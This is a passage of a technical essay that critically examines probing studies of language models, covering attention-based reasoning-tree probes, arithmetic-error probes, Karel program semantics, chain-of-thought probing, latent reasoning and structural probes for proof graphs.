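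LLaMA's height score rises smoothly, much as it would from accumulation alone, but accumulation would not produce GPT-2's jump at layer 10. The plot of GPT-2's average attention also treats each layer separately, so accumulation doesn't affect it. The timing is therefore good evidence about GPT-2 but poor evidence about LLaMA. Scores computed from each layer on its own would show whether accumulation explains LLaMA's rise.

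### What happens when heads are removed

Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a model might contain the tree by accident and never use it, so they also intervened on GPT-2 by removing parts of it. The intervention matters because their title uses the word "mechanistic". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the narrow technical sense of that word requires a causal account of how a model's internal representations produce its output, and excludes methods that only find correlations. Probe scores don't meet that standard, but the intervention at least tests for causes.

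The experiment sorts attention heads by what they respond to. For each head $h$, let $a_h(r)$ be the average attention that the last token gives to the $r$-th smallest number in the list. The size entropy is

$$E_h = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{r=1}^{16} a_h(r)\log a_h(r).$$

Size entropy is 0 for a head that always attends to the same rank and 1 for a head that attends equally to all ranks. A head that splits its attention evenly between the two smallest numbers has a size entropy of log 2/log 16, or 0.25. Position entropy is the same measure applied to places in the list instead of ranks. Since the lists are in random order, a head that always attends to the first place has a position entropy of 0 and a size entropy close to 1. Most heads in the fine-tuned model specialise in either rank or position.

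Hou and colleagues then switched heads off, starting with those that had the lowest entropy. Removing the 10 per cent of heads most sensitive to size caused a large drop in accuracy, while removing the 40 per cent most sensitive to position made little difference. At k = 1 the model stayed accurate without 90 per cent of them.

Switching off the size-sensitive heads lowers GPT-2's accuracy, which shows that the model relies on them. But any method of finding the k-th smallest number needs such heads, including the counting method. Size entropy doesn't take the tree into account, so a head that always attends to the largest number gets the same score as one that always attends to the answer. Switching off a head also disables it for every token, while MechanisticProbe reads only the last token's attention, so the loss of accuracy could come from disrupting comparisons between earlier tokens.

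Hou and colleagues claim "a causal relationship between our probing scores and LM performance". They argue that size-sensitive heads affect the probe scores and that removing these heads affects accuracy. But if removing a head changes both the attention pattern and the answer, the two changes have a common cause, and one need not cause the other. After the removal, the code in *MechanisticProbe* measures only accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show how far the probe scores fell.

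The tree implies a more specific prediction that can be tested without a probe. If GPT-2 first selects 1 and 3 from the list 7, 3, 9, 1 and then chooses 3, disabling only the late heads that single out the answer should make it output 1 more often, but rarely 7 or 9. Disabling the early size-sensitive heads should produce wrong answers from anywhere in the list.

### Correlation with accuracy and robustness

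For LLaMA, Hou and colleagues report correlations rather than an intervention. They drew 64 to 128 ProofWriter puzzles at random, measured the 4-shot model's accuracy and both probe scores on that batch, and repeated this 2,048 times. Across batches, accuracy correlated with the height score at 0.71, so the two share about half their variance. Accuracy correlated with the usefulness score at only 0.27, and the two probe scores were uncorrelated.

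These correlations are between batches, because a probe score exists only for a set of puzzles, so they don't show that the tree is easier to read in the puzzles that LLaMA gets right. The *MechanisticProbe* code also picks new solved examples for the prompt between measuring accuracy and recording attention, so the attention weights don't come from the runs that produced the scored answers.

Puzzle length is one possible common cause. The code draws each batch from depth-1 puzzles of all lengths, and LLaMA's accuracy and height score are both higher on the shortest puzzles than on the longest. But the two probe scores don't rise and fall together, as they should if length explained the result, since the usefulness score depends on length even more. Some puzzles may be easier for other reasons, such as familiar wording that makes rules easier both to recognise and to apply.

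The low correlation for usefulness weakens the case that LLaMA reasons along the tree, since finding the useful statements is supposed to be the first step. Even the fine-tuned LLaMA, which answers every puzzle correctly, has a usefulness score of only 17.33 with 24 statements. Either it selects the statements in a way that the averaged attention doesn't show, or it doesn't select them as the tree requires.

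In the robustness test, Hou and colleagues added noise to each puzzle by negating one useless statement, which should not change the right answer. For example, "Erin is cold" became "That Erin is cold is false". LLaMA's accuracy fell by around 10 per cent in batches with a height score below 0.7 and rose by around 4 per cent in batches with high scores. Hou and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model is more robust when it encodes the correct tree.

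Robustness would keep the model's accuracy level, so it doesn't explain the rise. The code again draws new solved examples for the second measurement, which adds noise unrelated to the negated statement. The code may also pick the wrong statement to negate. It checks whether the statement's text occurs in the proof, but the proofs seem to contain only labels. If so, the check never finds a match, and the code always negates the first statement, even when the answer depends on it. The released code repeats the sampling 1,024 times rather than 2,048, so it may not be the version that produced the published figures. Until someone reruns the test, it adds little evidence beyond the correlation.

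### Do attention weights explain a model's answer?

Even a perfect probe score wouldn't show whether attention weights, the probe's input, reveal what a model bases its answer on. Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that they often don't. Their experiments used simple recurrent networks with an attention mechanism, as *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) points out, not transformers.

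Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, describe the two main tests. Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as gradients, which indicate how much the output would change with a small change to the word's vector. The measures often disagreed. They then searched for very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, and found them. That is easy to imagine when two tokens carry the same value vector $v$, because weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same result as 0.1 and 0.9:

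$$0.9v + 0.1v = 0.1v + 0.9v = v.$$

If many sets of weights lead to the same prediction, the argument goes, then no one set can be the explanation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that Jain and Wallace's search varied each attention weight independently of the parameters that compute it, so it may have found weights the network would never produce. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) says Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that these alternative weights perform less reliably than the learned ones, and that Jain and Wallace had therefore not proved their case. The survey still advises extreme caution in drawing conclusions from attention patterns. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) mentions a later argument that whether attention explains a prediction depends heavily on the task.

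The objection about alternative weights does apply to reasoning trees. If GPT-2 could give the same answers with a very different attention pattern, the task doesn't require the pattern it learned. Zhong and Andreas cite a proof that transformers can recognise balanced parentheses with almost arbitrary attention patterns, and they confirm it in their own models. But Hou and colleagues found much the same pattern in eight separately fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, and again when they fine-tuned only some of the parameters. So the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, although all the copies started from the same pretrained model.

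Serrano and Smith tested importance more directly in 2019 by removing tokens and seeing how soon the model's decision changed. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), rankings that combined attention weights with gradients predicted the effect better than attention weights alone, which are all that MechanisticProbe uses.

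A different repair concerns what attention moves, since a large weight on a short vector may contribute less than a small weight on a long one. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed in 2020 to take the length of the transformed value vector into account, an approach that *Order in the Court* (2021) lists among the remedies for analysing raw weights. If $f(x_j)$ is the vector that the head would add for token $j$ at full attention, the relevant quantity is

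$$\lVert A[i,j]\,f(x_j)\rVert = A[i,j]\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert.$$

Suppose that the last token gives 3 a weight of 0.45 and 7 a weight of 0.05, but the vector for 7 is ten times as long. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector, in units of the shorter one, gives contributions of 0.45 for 3 and 0.50 for 7, so a probe that reads only the weights would get the order wrong. The published scores don't show whether this happens in GPT-2 or LLaMA. Saphra and Wiegreffe count multiplying by vector length among the "longstanding solutions" to problems with attention weights, and the same nearest-neighbours classifier could easily take these products as input.

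*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) also tested attention averaged over heads, which is MechanisticProbe's input. It compared cases in which a model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases in which it used the word anyway.

Where most of the failures occurred, attention to the forbidden word in the instruction averaged 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both. This is a different task, and the figures are averaged over layers as well as heads, while MechanisticProbe keeps the layers separate. But the nearly equal averages are a reason not to read LLaMA's low usefulness scores on long puzzles as evidence that the model ignores the right statements, since averaging can hide whatever separates failures from successes.

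## Does a probe read an intermediate result from a hidden state, or compute it?

A hidden state can store a whole problem, but the few attention weights that MechanisticProbe reads cannot. A probe on hidden states therefore has more room to compute an intermediate result itself. Four studies of arithmetic and short programs are detailed enough to check whether this happens.

### A right answer behind a wrong one

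Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, on about 320,000 three-digit additions with sums below 1,000. The model got about 1 per cent of them wrong. All but one of its 3,329 wrong answers had the wrong hundreds digit, so the probes predict only that digit. For the probes, Sun and colleagues chose 800 additions, about half of which the model gets wrong, and used 560 for training and 240 for testing. They recorded the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the answer.

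Some probes learned to predict the digit the model was about to give, and others learned to predict the correct digit. In the last layers, the best probes of both kinds were more than 90 per cent accurate. The model's digit is wrong in about half of the additions, so the second kind of probe can't have reached this accuracy by repeating the model's answer. Either the hidden state contains the correct digit even when the model gives a wrong one, or the probe reads the two numbers being added from the hidden state and adds them.

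To decide between these, Sun and colleagues trained small neural networks as probes to read the six digits of the two numbers at layer 5 of 26, with 88 to 100 per cent accuracy. The argument is that if the probes could add, they should be able to predict the sum wherever they can read the numbers. But they predict it well only in much deeper layers, so they are probably not adding.

This shows that the probes can't add the numbers in the form layer 5 stores them in. Later layers may store the same numbers in a form that is easier to add. The probes' accuracy would then rise with depth even if the model had only rearranged the numbers and the probes still did the sum.

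Whether that could happen depends partly on whether the probe can carry. If it can't, its success in the deep layers is good evidence that the model has done the carrying. A linear probe can't carry in general, but it can for the hundreds digit. Suppose a hidden state stores the two numbers $a$ and $b$ as plain magnitudes. A linear probe that rounds its output to the nearest whole number can then use

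$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{round}\Big(\frac{a+b}{100} - 0.495\Big).$$

For 327 + 471 = 798, this gives 7.485, which rounds to 7. For 327 + 475 = 802, it gives 7.525, which rounds to 8. The second addition needs a carry into the hundreds, and the rounding accounts for it. The same method fails for the tens digit, which rises from 0 to 9 and then starts again as the sum grows. Sun and colleagues chose the hundreds digit for a good reason, but it is also the digit that a linear probe could most easily compute by itself.

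Their other results make this less likely. They did try a linear probe with rounding, and it performed poorly in every layer, which suggests that the model doesn't store the numbers as plain magnitudes (although 560 examples may also have been too few). The probes that worked were a linear classifier with separate weights for each digit, a neural network with 512 hidden units, and a circular probe. The circular probe projects the hidden state onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle, as one reads the hour from a clock. If the model stores the digits of $a$ and $b$ on circles too, adding them means adding angles, and

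$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

requires products of stored values, which neither the linear classifier nor the circular probe can form. The success of these two simple probes is therefore better evidence than the comparison with layer 5 that the model did at least part of the addition.

Sun and colleagues think it most plausible that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result rather than read a clean copy of the right answer from the model. In a further experiment consistent with this, they trained a probe to detect errors and applied it to the steps of written solutions to word problems, where it correctly flagged 178 wrong steps. When they told the model that each of these steps looked suspicious and had it redo the calculation, the model corrected only 21 of them (11.8 per cent).

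### New meanings for the same commands

A more direct test is to keep the hidden states and change the rule the probe has to learn. For the additions, a researcher could retrain the probe to predict $a - b$, rounded down to whole hundreds. This would be as easy to learn as the sum for a probe that does its own arithmetic on plain magnitudes, since only the sign of one weight changes, but much harder for a probe that reads a sum from the model. The arbitrary ranking suggested above for the number task relies on the same idea.

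Jin and Rinard (2023) ran a test of this kind in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a 350-million-parameter transformer on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language whose commands steer a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. Before each program, the training text shows five starting grids and the grids that the program turns them into, but never the grids in between. The trained model wrote a correct program for 92.4 per cent of new sets of grids.

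Jin and Rinard recorded the model's hidden state at each step as it wrote its programs, and averaged it over the layers. They trained probes to predict which way the robot would be facing at that point, how far it would be from its starting square and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

A high score could mean that the model keeps track of the robot. But the hidden state might also contain just the starting grids and a list of the commands so far, in which case the probe would learn to execute the commands. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. A control task would give each state random features, but then there would be no rule for the probe to execute. They instead reassigned the meanings of the commands in two ways:

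| Command | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| move | move | move | turn left |
| turnRight | turn right | turn left | move |
| turnLeft | turn left | turn right | turn right |
| putMarker | put down a marker | put down a marker | turn left |
| pickMarker | pick up a marker | pick up a marker | turn right |

Take the program move, turnRight, move, putMarker. The robot starts at (0, 0), facing north, with no obstacles nearby. Its position and direction after each command are:

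| Command | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| move | (0, 1), north | (0, 1), north | (0, 0), west |
| turnRight | (0, 1), east | (0, 1), west | (−1, 0), west |
| move | (1, 1), east | (−1, 1), west | (−1, 0), south |
| putMarker | (1, 1), east | (−1, 1), west | (−1, 0), east |

Jin and Rinard only train a new probe on the new positions. They don't retrain the model or run it again, so its hidden states are the same in all three cases. If the hidden state only records the commands, the new probe should learn the new meanings about as easily as the old one learned the original meanings. If the hidden state instead contains the robot's actual position, (1, 1) facing east, the probe has to convert it. For the flip meaning, it can mirror the position. For the adversarial meaning, the actual position isn't enough. Under the original meaning, the program leaves the robot at (1,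 1) facing east with or without its last command. Under the adversarial meaning, the robot faces east with that command and south without it.

These are the scores at the end of the model's training:

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

All three probes score highest with the original meaning and lowest with the adversarial one. Jin and Rinard therefore reject the syntactic record hypothesis and conclude that the probe's own learning can't explain a statistically significant part of the score.

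The test also worked as it should at a point early in training when the model answered every request with nine pickMarker commands. Probes scored well then because they had little to learn, but they scored about as well with the flip meaning, so the difference between the two scores was close to zero.

The size of the differences is harder to interpret. The flip meaning mirrors the original, so it should be about equally hard to execute from a record. Its lower score is therefore evidence that the hidden states favour the original meaning. The difference is only 1.7 points for the two-layer network, but this may understate the model's contribution, because a probe can get the flipped position by mirroring the real one.

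The difference is larger with the adversarial meaning, but the rule is also harder. In the original language, two of the five commands don't affect the robot's position or direction, so the probe can ignore them. In the adversarial version, every command moves or turns the robot, so a probe that executes a record would have more to track and might score lower for that reason alone. A fairer reassignment would swap pickMarker with turnRight and putMarker with move. Two commands would then still not affect the robot's position, but the real position would be of little use to the probe.

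The text before the program could also favour the original meaning. It includes the five final grids, which show where the robot ends up under that meaning. A hidden state that merely stored these grids would help a probe predict the robot's real positions, especially near the end of the program, but would help less with the adversarial ones.

The two-layer probe's scores for earlier and later points in the program suggest that the hidden states also contain a record of the commands. For the robot's state two commands earlier, the probe scores 85.4 with the original meaning and 83.1 with the adversarial one, so it can interpret past commands almost as well under a meaning the model never encountered. For the state two commands ahead, it scores 77.3 and 65.6. The model hasn't written those commands yet, so the probe has no record of them to interpret and has to rely on the final grids or on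 something the model has worked out in advance.

### Sub-answers before the written reasoning

In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) studied whether models that write out their reasoning have already worked out the answer before they start writing. They used short problems with single-digit values, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". They trained a separate linear probe for each token, layer and variable on 10,000 problems and tested the probes on 2,000.

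The results below are for Qwen2.5 7B, from the April 2025 version. "Before" is the best accuracy at any token of the problem, and "during" is the best at any token of the written solution.

| Problem | Variable | Before | During |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | B | 99.7 | 100 |
| | A | 54.7 | 100 |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | C | 99.8 | 100 |
| | B | 49.0 | 100 |
| | A | 25.1 | 100 |

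For eight of the nine models that Kudo and colleagues tested on the first problem, probes predicted B with more than 90 per cent accuracy before the written solution. They concluded that models solve the single-step parts of a problem as soon as they read them and leave the rest for the written reasoning. The models even seemed to solve parts they didn't need. When a problem contained an irrelevant equation, such as C = 4 + 5, probes predicted C with 99.1 per cent accuracy before the written solution and 34.5 per cent during it.

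But the probes could have produced the high scores by themselves. There are only 110 ways to add or subtract two digits and get a single digit, so each expression appears about 90 times on average in 10,000 training problems. A test problem can have new variable names and a new first equation, but its expression for B will almost always have appeared in training. If the probe can detect "2 + 3" in the hidden state, it can output the label it learned for that expression, 5.

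Even without memorising anything, a linear probe can add two stored digits $a$ and $b$, since no carry is needed. It gives each possible answer $i$ the score

$$i\,(a+b) - \frac{i^2}{2},$$

which is linear in $a$ and $b$ and highest when $i = a + b$. For 2 and 3, the answers 4, 5 and 6 get scores of 12, 12.5 and 12, so the probe chooses 5.

In a later version, retitled *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo and colleagues used training and test problems with no arithmetic expressions in common. The probe's accuracy for B in the first problem was then only 50.5 per cent before the written solution, but still 100 per cent during it. They now conclude that the models appear to compute their answers, including the single-step ones, while writing the solution.

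The shared expressions probably made B look solved in the earlier version. If the model had already computed 5 and stored it in the same form for every expression, a probe trained on 1 + 4 and 0 + 5 should have recognised it for 2 + 3. A probe that added the stored digits should also have worked on new expressions. The drop therefore counts against both explanations and leaves memorisation as the most likely source of the 99.7 per cent. The remaining 50.5 per cent doesn't require the model to have computed B either, since a probe that can read only "7 +" has only three possible answers, 7, 8 and 9.

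The probe's 100 per cent accuracy during the written solution is weak evidence on its own, because the model writes "B = 5" in that solution and the probe can read the value from there. The timing is more informative. In the April version, accuracy for A first passed 90 per cent when the model repeated "A = 1 + B" after writing "B = 5", two equations before it wrote "A = 6". The probe therefore wasn't just reading a printed answer, though it could still have added 1 and 5 itself.

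In the April version, Kudo and colleagues also intervened on Qwen2.5 7B. While the model solved a problem with B = 2 + 4, they replaced some of its hidden states with those from a problem with B = 2 + 3. Replacing the states at the end of the equation for B, in layer 12 and above, always changed the final answer from 7 to 6, while replacing those at the next three tokens never did. They took this as support for the probe results. However, the replaced states include those at the equation's last digit, where the two problems differ, so the intervention would have changed the answer even if those states contained only the digit and not the sum.

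When Kudo and colleagues made the same replacement but forced the model to write out the original reasoning with B = 2 + 4, the final answer was always 7. Any information about B in the states before the written solution therefore affected the answer only through what the model wrote.

### Reading a result with the model's own output layer

Some models are trained to reason through a series of vectors instead of written words. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studies one such method, CODI, in which a model learns both to write out its steps and to answer after a fixed number of latent steps, which is six in this study. In each latent step, the model produces a vector that it feeds back to itself.

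The task is a chain of multiplications in which only the remainder after division by 50 counts. Each step multiplies the previous result by the next input and adds 1:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}.$$

For the inputs 7, 3 and 9, the intermediate result is $s_2 = 7 \times 3 + 1 = 22$. The answer is $s_3 = 22 \times 9 + 1 = 199$, which leaves a remainder of 49.

Liang and Pan looked for $s_2$ in a small transformer with three layers. Their linear probes could read it from the start of the latent steps until the end, with a confidence close to 1. A linear probe can't multiply a stored 7 by a stored 3, so this is harder to dismiss than a sum of two digits, although memorised pairs of inputs could still help. They also used a method with nothing to memorise, the logit lens. It takes the hidden state $h$ from any layer and passes it through the model's own output layer:

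$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h) + b_U\big),$$

where LN is the usual rescaling step and $W_U$ and $b_U$ are the parameters that the model uses to predict its next token. Since the researcher trains nothing, the logit lens can't learn the task. It gave the correct $s_2$ an average probability of between 0.36 and 0.71 in the six latent steps, compared with 0.02 for a guess among 50 values. This is the clearest case in the four studies of a result that the model has computed and the researcher only reads.

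Even so, some of the hidden states in which $s_2$ is readable matter more for the answer than others. Liang and Pan changed the second input, which made the answer wrong, and then restored the original hidden state at one position at a time. Restoring it at the marker just before the latent steps, after the second layer, always corrected the answer. This worked about 80 per cent of the time at the first latent step, and about 70 per cent at the second in the lower layers. It never worked at the later steps, though $s_2$ was still readable there. The earlier positions still held the wrong value, which may have outweighed a single correct copy.

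The model seems to handle the last input, 9 in the example, differently, copying it directly to the token that produces the answer. In several heads, that token gives a high attention weight to the last input. Probes couldn't read the last input in any of the latent steps, but they could read it at the answer token with a probability of about 0.85. When Liang and Pan changed the last input, restoring the hidden states of the latent steps never recovered the original answer, while restoring the hidden state at the answer token after the second layer always did.

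The model can use this direct route without taking a shortcut, because the calculation needs the last input only for its final multiplication. It can compute 22 in the latent steps, then fetch the 9 at the end and multiply the two. The late attention in this model therefore carries an input to where the model computes the answer. In fine-tuned GPT-2, by contrast, the late attention may only copy an answer that the model has already chosen.

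With three multiplications instead of two, both intermediate results were readable. With four to 31, only the last one or two were readable. The model may be able to skip much of the earlier work because some multiplications discard information. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible remainders after division by 50, so it no longer matters whether the previous result was 2, 7 or 12. Of the possible inputs from 1 to 49, 29 share a factor with 50, so multiplying by any of them discards information in this way.

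If the divisor is a prime number such as 41, no multiplication loses information, and the answer depends on the whole chain. For long chains of this kind, Liang and Pan found no readable intermediate results in the latent steps. The model's accuracy also dropped sharply, so it probably failed to compute the intermediate results, rather than storing them in a form the logit lens can't read.

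## Do hidden states encode the dependency graph of a proof?

The studies of arithmetic and short programs looked for single results, such as a digit or a robot's position. A proof also has a structure, because each conclusion depends on particular earlier statements. In *From Chains to DAGs*, Zhong, He and Mesgarani (2026) trained probes to recover this structure from hidden states. They represent a proof as a reasoning DAG, a directed acyclic graph with statements as nodes and an edge from each premise to what follows from it. The first version covered each statement's depth in the graph and the distance between pairs of statements. Later versions added a probe for the edges themselves, tests during text generation, and an intervention.

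### The structural probe

The method comes from research on grammar. Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced the structural probe in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. A parse tree links the words of a sentence, and the distance $d(i,j)$ between two words is the number of links on the path between them. The probe is a matrix $B$, which training adjusts until

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \approx d(i,j),$$

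where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the hidden states of the two words. Another matrix does the same for depth, so that $\lVert Bh_i\rVert^2$ matches the word's depth in the tree.

Squaring the distance lets it equal the number of links between any two words in a tree, provided each link has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. For example, if word a links to b and b links to c, then a and c are two links apart. With the three words at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the squared distance from a to c is also 2. With the words on a line at 0, 1 and 2, it is 4, which is too large.

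Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines. They took this as evidence that the geometry of the models' vectors contains entire parse trees.

### Turning a proof into a graph

Zhong and colleagues take their proofs from ProofWriter, the set of logic puzzles that Hou and colleagues also used. In the dependency graph, the nodes are the facts and conclusions in a proof, and each use of a rule is represented by edges from its premises to its conclusion.

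Suppose a puzzle states that Erin is cold and that Erin is kind. Its rules make cold people rough, rough people white, and anyone who is rough, white and kind smart. The proof that Erin is smart then has five nodes and five edges:

```
cold --> rough --> white --> smart
           |                 ^  ^
           +-----------------+  |
                   kind --------+
```

Depth starts from the longest path to the final conclusion. If $r(v)$ is the number of edges on that path from statement $v$, then

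$$d_v = \max_u r(u) - r(v).$$

| Statement | Longest path to the conclusion | Depth | Stated in the puzzle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erin is cold | 3 | 0 | yes |
| Erin is rough | 2 | 1 | no |
| Erin is white | 1 | 2 | no |
| Erin is kind | 1 | 2 | yes |
| Erin is smart | 0 | 3 | no |

The shortest path would put "rough" only one step from the end, because the last rule uses it directly. The longest path also counts its use in deriving "white". Facts usually have a low depth, but "Erin is kind" has depth 2 because the proof doesn't use it until the last step.

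The distance between two statements is the number of edges on the longest directed path from one to the other. It is 2 for "rough" and "smart", 3 for "cold" and "smart", and undefined for "kind" and "white", since neither leads to the other. Two statements are adjacent if a single edge joins them, even if a longer path does too, so "rough" and "smart" are adjacent although their distance is 2.

### What the probes read

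In this experiment, Zhong and colleagues give the frozen model the full theory (all the puzzle's facts and rules), followed by a single node's sentence on a new line, with no question. They repeat this for each node, averaging the hidden states over the tokens of the node's sentence at one layer to get a vector $z_v$.

The researchers supply the statement "Erin is white", so the model doesn't have to generate it. A good probe score can show that the model relates a given statement to the theory, but not that it would derive that statement as a step toward an answer.

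The depth probe is linear, with $\hat d_v = w^\top z_v$. For two statements $u$ and $v$ from the same proof, with $u$ one level deeper, training minimises

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-(\hat d_u - \hat d_v)}\big).$$

The loss depends only on the differences between predictions. It is 0.13 if the probe puts $u$ above $v$ by 2, and 2.13 if it puts $u$ below $v$ by 2.

The distance probe in the first version takes the absolute difference between two vectors, one coordinate at a time, and forms a weighted sum,

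$$\widehat{\mathrm{dist}}(u,v) = a^\top |z_u - z_v|,$$

with a squared-error loss. This departs from Hewitt and Manning, who squared a length. Three statements at 0, 1 and 2 on a line now get the right distances of 1, 1 and 2, so one coordinate that stores depth is enough for a chain.

Each of these two probes has one parameter per dimension of the hidden state and no constant term. A depth probe this simple can't follow a series of rules through a stored theory, so it is unlikely to have learned to construct proofs. The greater risk is that depth correlates with some simpler property that the hidden states also encode.

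The first version rebuilds the graph by joining two statements if their predicted distance and the gap between their predicted depths are both below chosen thresholds. The edge points from the shallower to the deeper statement, which rules out cycles. Later versions replace the depth-gap threshold with a threshold on the adjacency probe's output.

### What changes from layer to layer

The main model is Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters. Zhong and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well the probes order statements by depth and pairs of statements by distance within each proof. A correlation of 1 means a perfect order. All the scores rise quickly in the early layers, peak across a broad band of middle layers and then decline slightly. Judging by the chart axes in the paper's first version, the correlation peaks at about 0.6 for distance and between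 0.75 and 0.95 for depth.

A worked example shows the graphs that the probes recover from several layers. At layer 0, the order is close to random. At layer 8, the graph includes up to four correct edges among many wrong ones. Layer 22 gives the best graph, with five of the six correct edges, few wrong ones and a nearly perfect order. By layer 28, the longest correct edge has disappeared and some wrong edges have returned. Later parts of the paper use layer 25, which is in the same middle range, to compare correct and incorrect answers.

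Zhong and colleagues also find that the probe predicts shallow statements best in earlier layers and deep statements best in later ones. They suggest that the model's representation shifts towards deeper dependencies as it processes the text. In the first version of the paper, they measure the probe's accuracy by the average absolute error of the predicted depth. This metric suits the probe poorly, because the probe is trained only on differences in depth.

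Suppose that two layers give these predictions for four statements:

| Correct depth | Prediction, earlier layer | Error | Prediction, later layer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |

Both layers order the statements perfectly and have the same training loss. The earlier layer looks better for shallow statements and the later one for deep statements only because every prediction is 1.5 higher in the later layer. The published pattern may be real, but this measure could also produce it even if the order hasn't changed. A probe trained to predict the depth itself would be a better test. Zhong and colleagues trained one, and its overall order scores were similar, but they don't use it to compare statements of different depths.

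Edges show a related pattern. Those that span several levels of depth become easier to recover in later layers than those between neighbouring levels do. Here the chart rescales each group of edges so that its worst layer is 0 and its best layer is 1, so it shows which layer is best for each group but not how much the group improves.

### Are the proofs really graphs?

Zhong and colleagues conclude that reasoning in language models isn't purely linear. To support that, the probes would have to recover structure that a simple chain lacks. In an appendix, they count all pairs of test statements by difference in depth. For comparison, the last column of the table below gives the corresponding counts calculated for 1,145 separate chains of six statements.

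| Depth gap | Pairs | Joined by an edge | Share joined | Pairs in 1,145 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,026 | 5,425 | 90.0% | 5,725 |
| 2 | 4,816 | 518 | 10.8% | 4,580 |
| 3 | 3,575 | 365 | 10.2% | 3,435 |
| 4 | 2,342 | 202 | 8.6% | 2,290 |
| 5 | 1,145 | 88 | 7.7% | 1,145 |

The test proofs are apparently almost all chains of six statements, with few side branches. The counts include some pairs of statements on different branches, because 601 pairs with a depth gap of 1 don't share an edge, and any such pair on the same path must share one. These proofs differ from plain chains mainly in their shortcuts, the edges that skip at least one level, which make up 1,173 of the 6,598 edges, or 18 per cent.

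On a chain, the distance between two statements equals the gap between their depths, so the distance probe can recover little beyond what the depth probe already recovers. Anyone who knew the exact depths could join every pair of statements one level apart and get an F1 of 86 out of 100 for the edges, without any evidence about which statements depend on which.

Joining every pair with different depths, always in the right direction, gives an F1 of 54. The first version's best edge F1 seems to lie between 50 and 60 and occurs at loose thresholds. At those thresholds the method joins most pairs, so a good depth order is enough to reach such a score. Zhong and colleagues instead see the wide range of thresholds that work about equally well as a sign that the probes capture meaningful structure.

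The shortcuts are where evidence of a graph could appear. In the worked example, the best reconstruction includes the longest edge. A fuller test would use only the pairs two or more levels apart and compare the adjacency probe with a rule given their exact depths. If the probe did clearly better, the hidden states would contain some information about dependencies beyond the order of the statements.

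### A cue that the baselines leave in place

Zhong and colleagues compare their probes with three baselines. Giving the model only the node's sentence, without the theory, leads to much lower scores than the full input. Replacing the hidden states with word counts (a bag of words) gives scores near chance for ProofWriter. Shuffling the depth and distance labels brings the scores down to about zero.

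They conclude that neither the probe's capacity nor shallow text features can explain the results. But the last baseline, like other label-shuffled controls, would be near zero for a probe of any capacity, so it doesn't rule out capacity as an explanation. The other two baselines make it unlikely that the probe relies on which adjectives tend to appear late in proofs.

Neither removes a simpler cue, which is whether the last line repeats earlier text. The theory contains every fact in the proof word for word, but not the conclusions, so "Erin is cold" on the last line is a repeat and "Erin is white" is new. A transformer can use attention to compare the last line with earlier text, and its hidden states may well record whether it found a match.

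A baseline given only the sentence can't detect whether that sentence appeared earlier. A baseline given word counts can't either. The theory "Erin is cold. Gary is kind." has the same counts as "Gary is cold. Erin is kind.", but only the first contains the sentence "Erin is cold". Both baselines could therefore fail even if the main probe only detected repeated sentences.

How far would that get it? In a chain of six statements, the fact is the only repeated sentence. Suppose a probe puts it first and the five conclusions in random order. On average:

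- its correlation with depth is 0.43;
- it puts two-thirds of all pairs in the right order;
- it finds the final conclusion in one case out of five.

A distance probe that only separates pairs with the fact from pairs without it has an average correlation of 0.28. Repetition could therefore explain much of the published scores, but not all of them. A probe that detects repetition would do best on what Zhong and colleagues call leaf accuracy, the share of the starting facts that the probe finds when it picks the statements with the lowest predicted depth. If it detected repetition perfectly, it would score 100 per cent, even with facts that enter the proof late.

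Something else must put the conclusions in order. The model may work out how many steps lead from the theory to each one, or it may just be more confident about some than others. A statement that follows in one step is easier to verify than one that takes five, so a direction in the hidden states that encodes confidence could order the whole chain and pick out the final conclusion. The model would have to do some inference to get that confidence, but it wouldn't need to represent which statement depends on which.

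The paper reports no control for repeated sentences and no probe of an untrained model, so part of the score could come from how any transformer mixes a sentence with the text before it.

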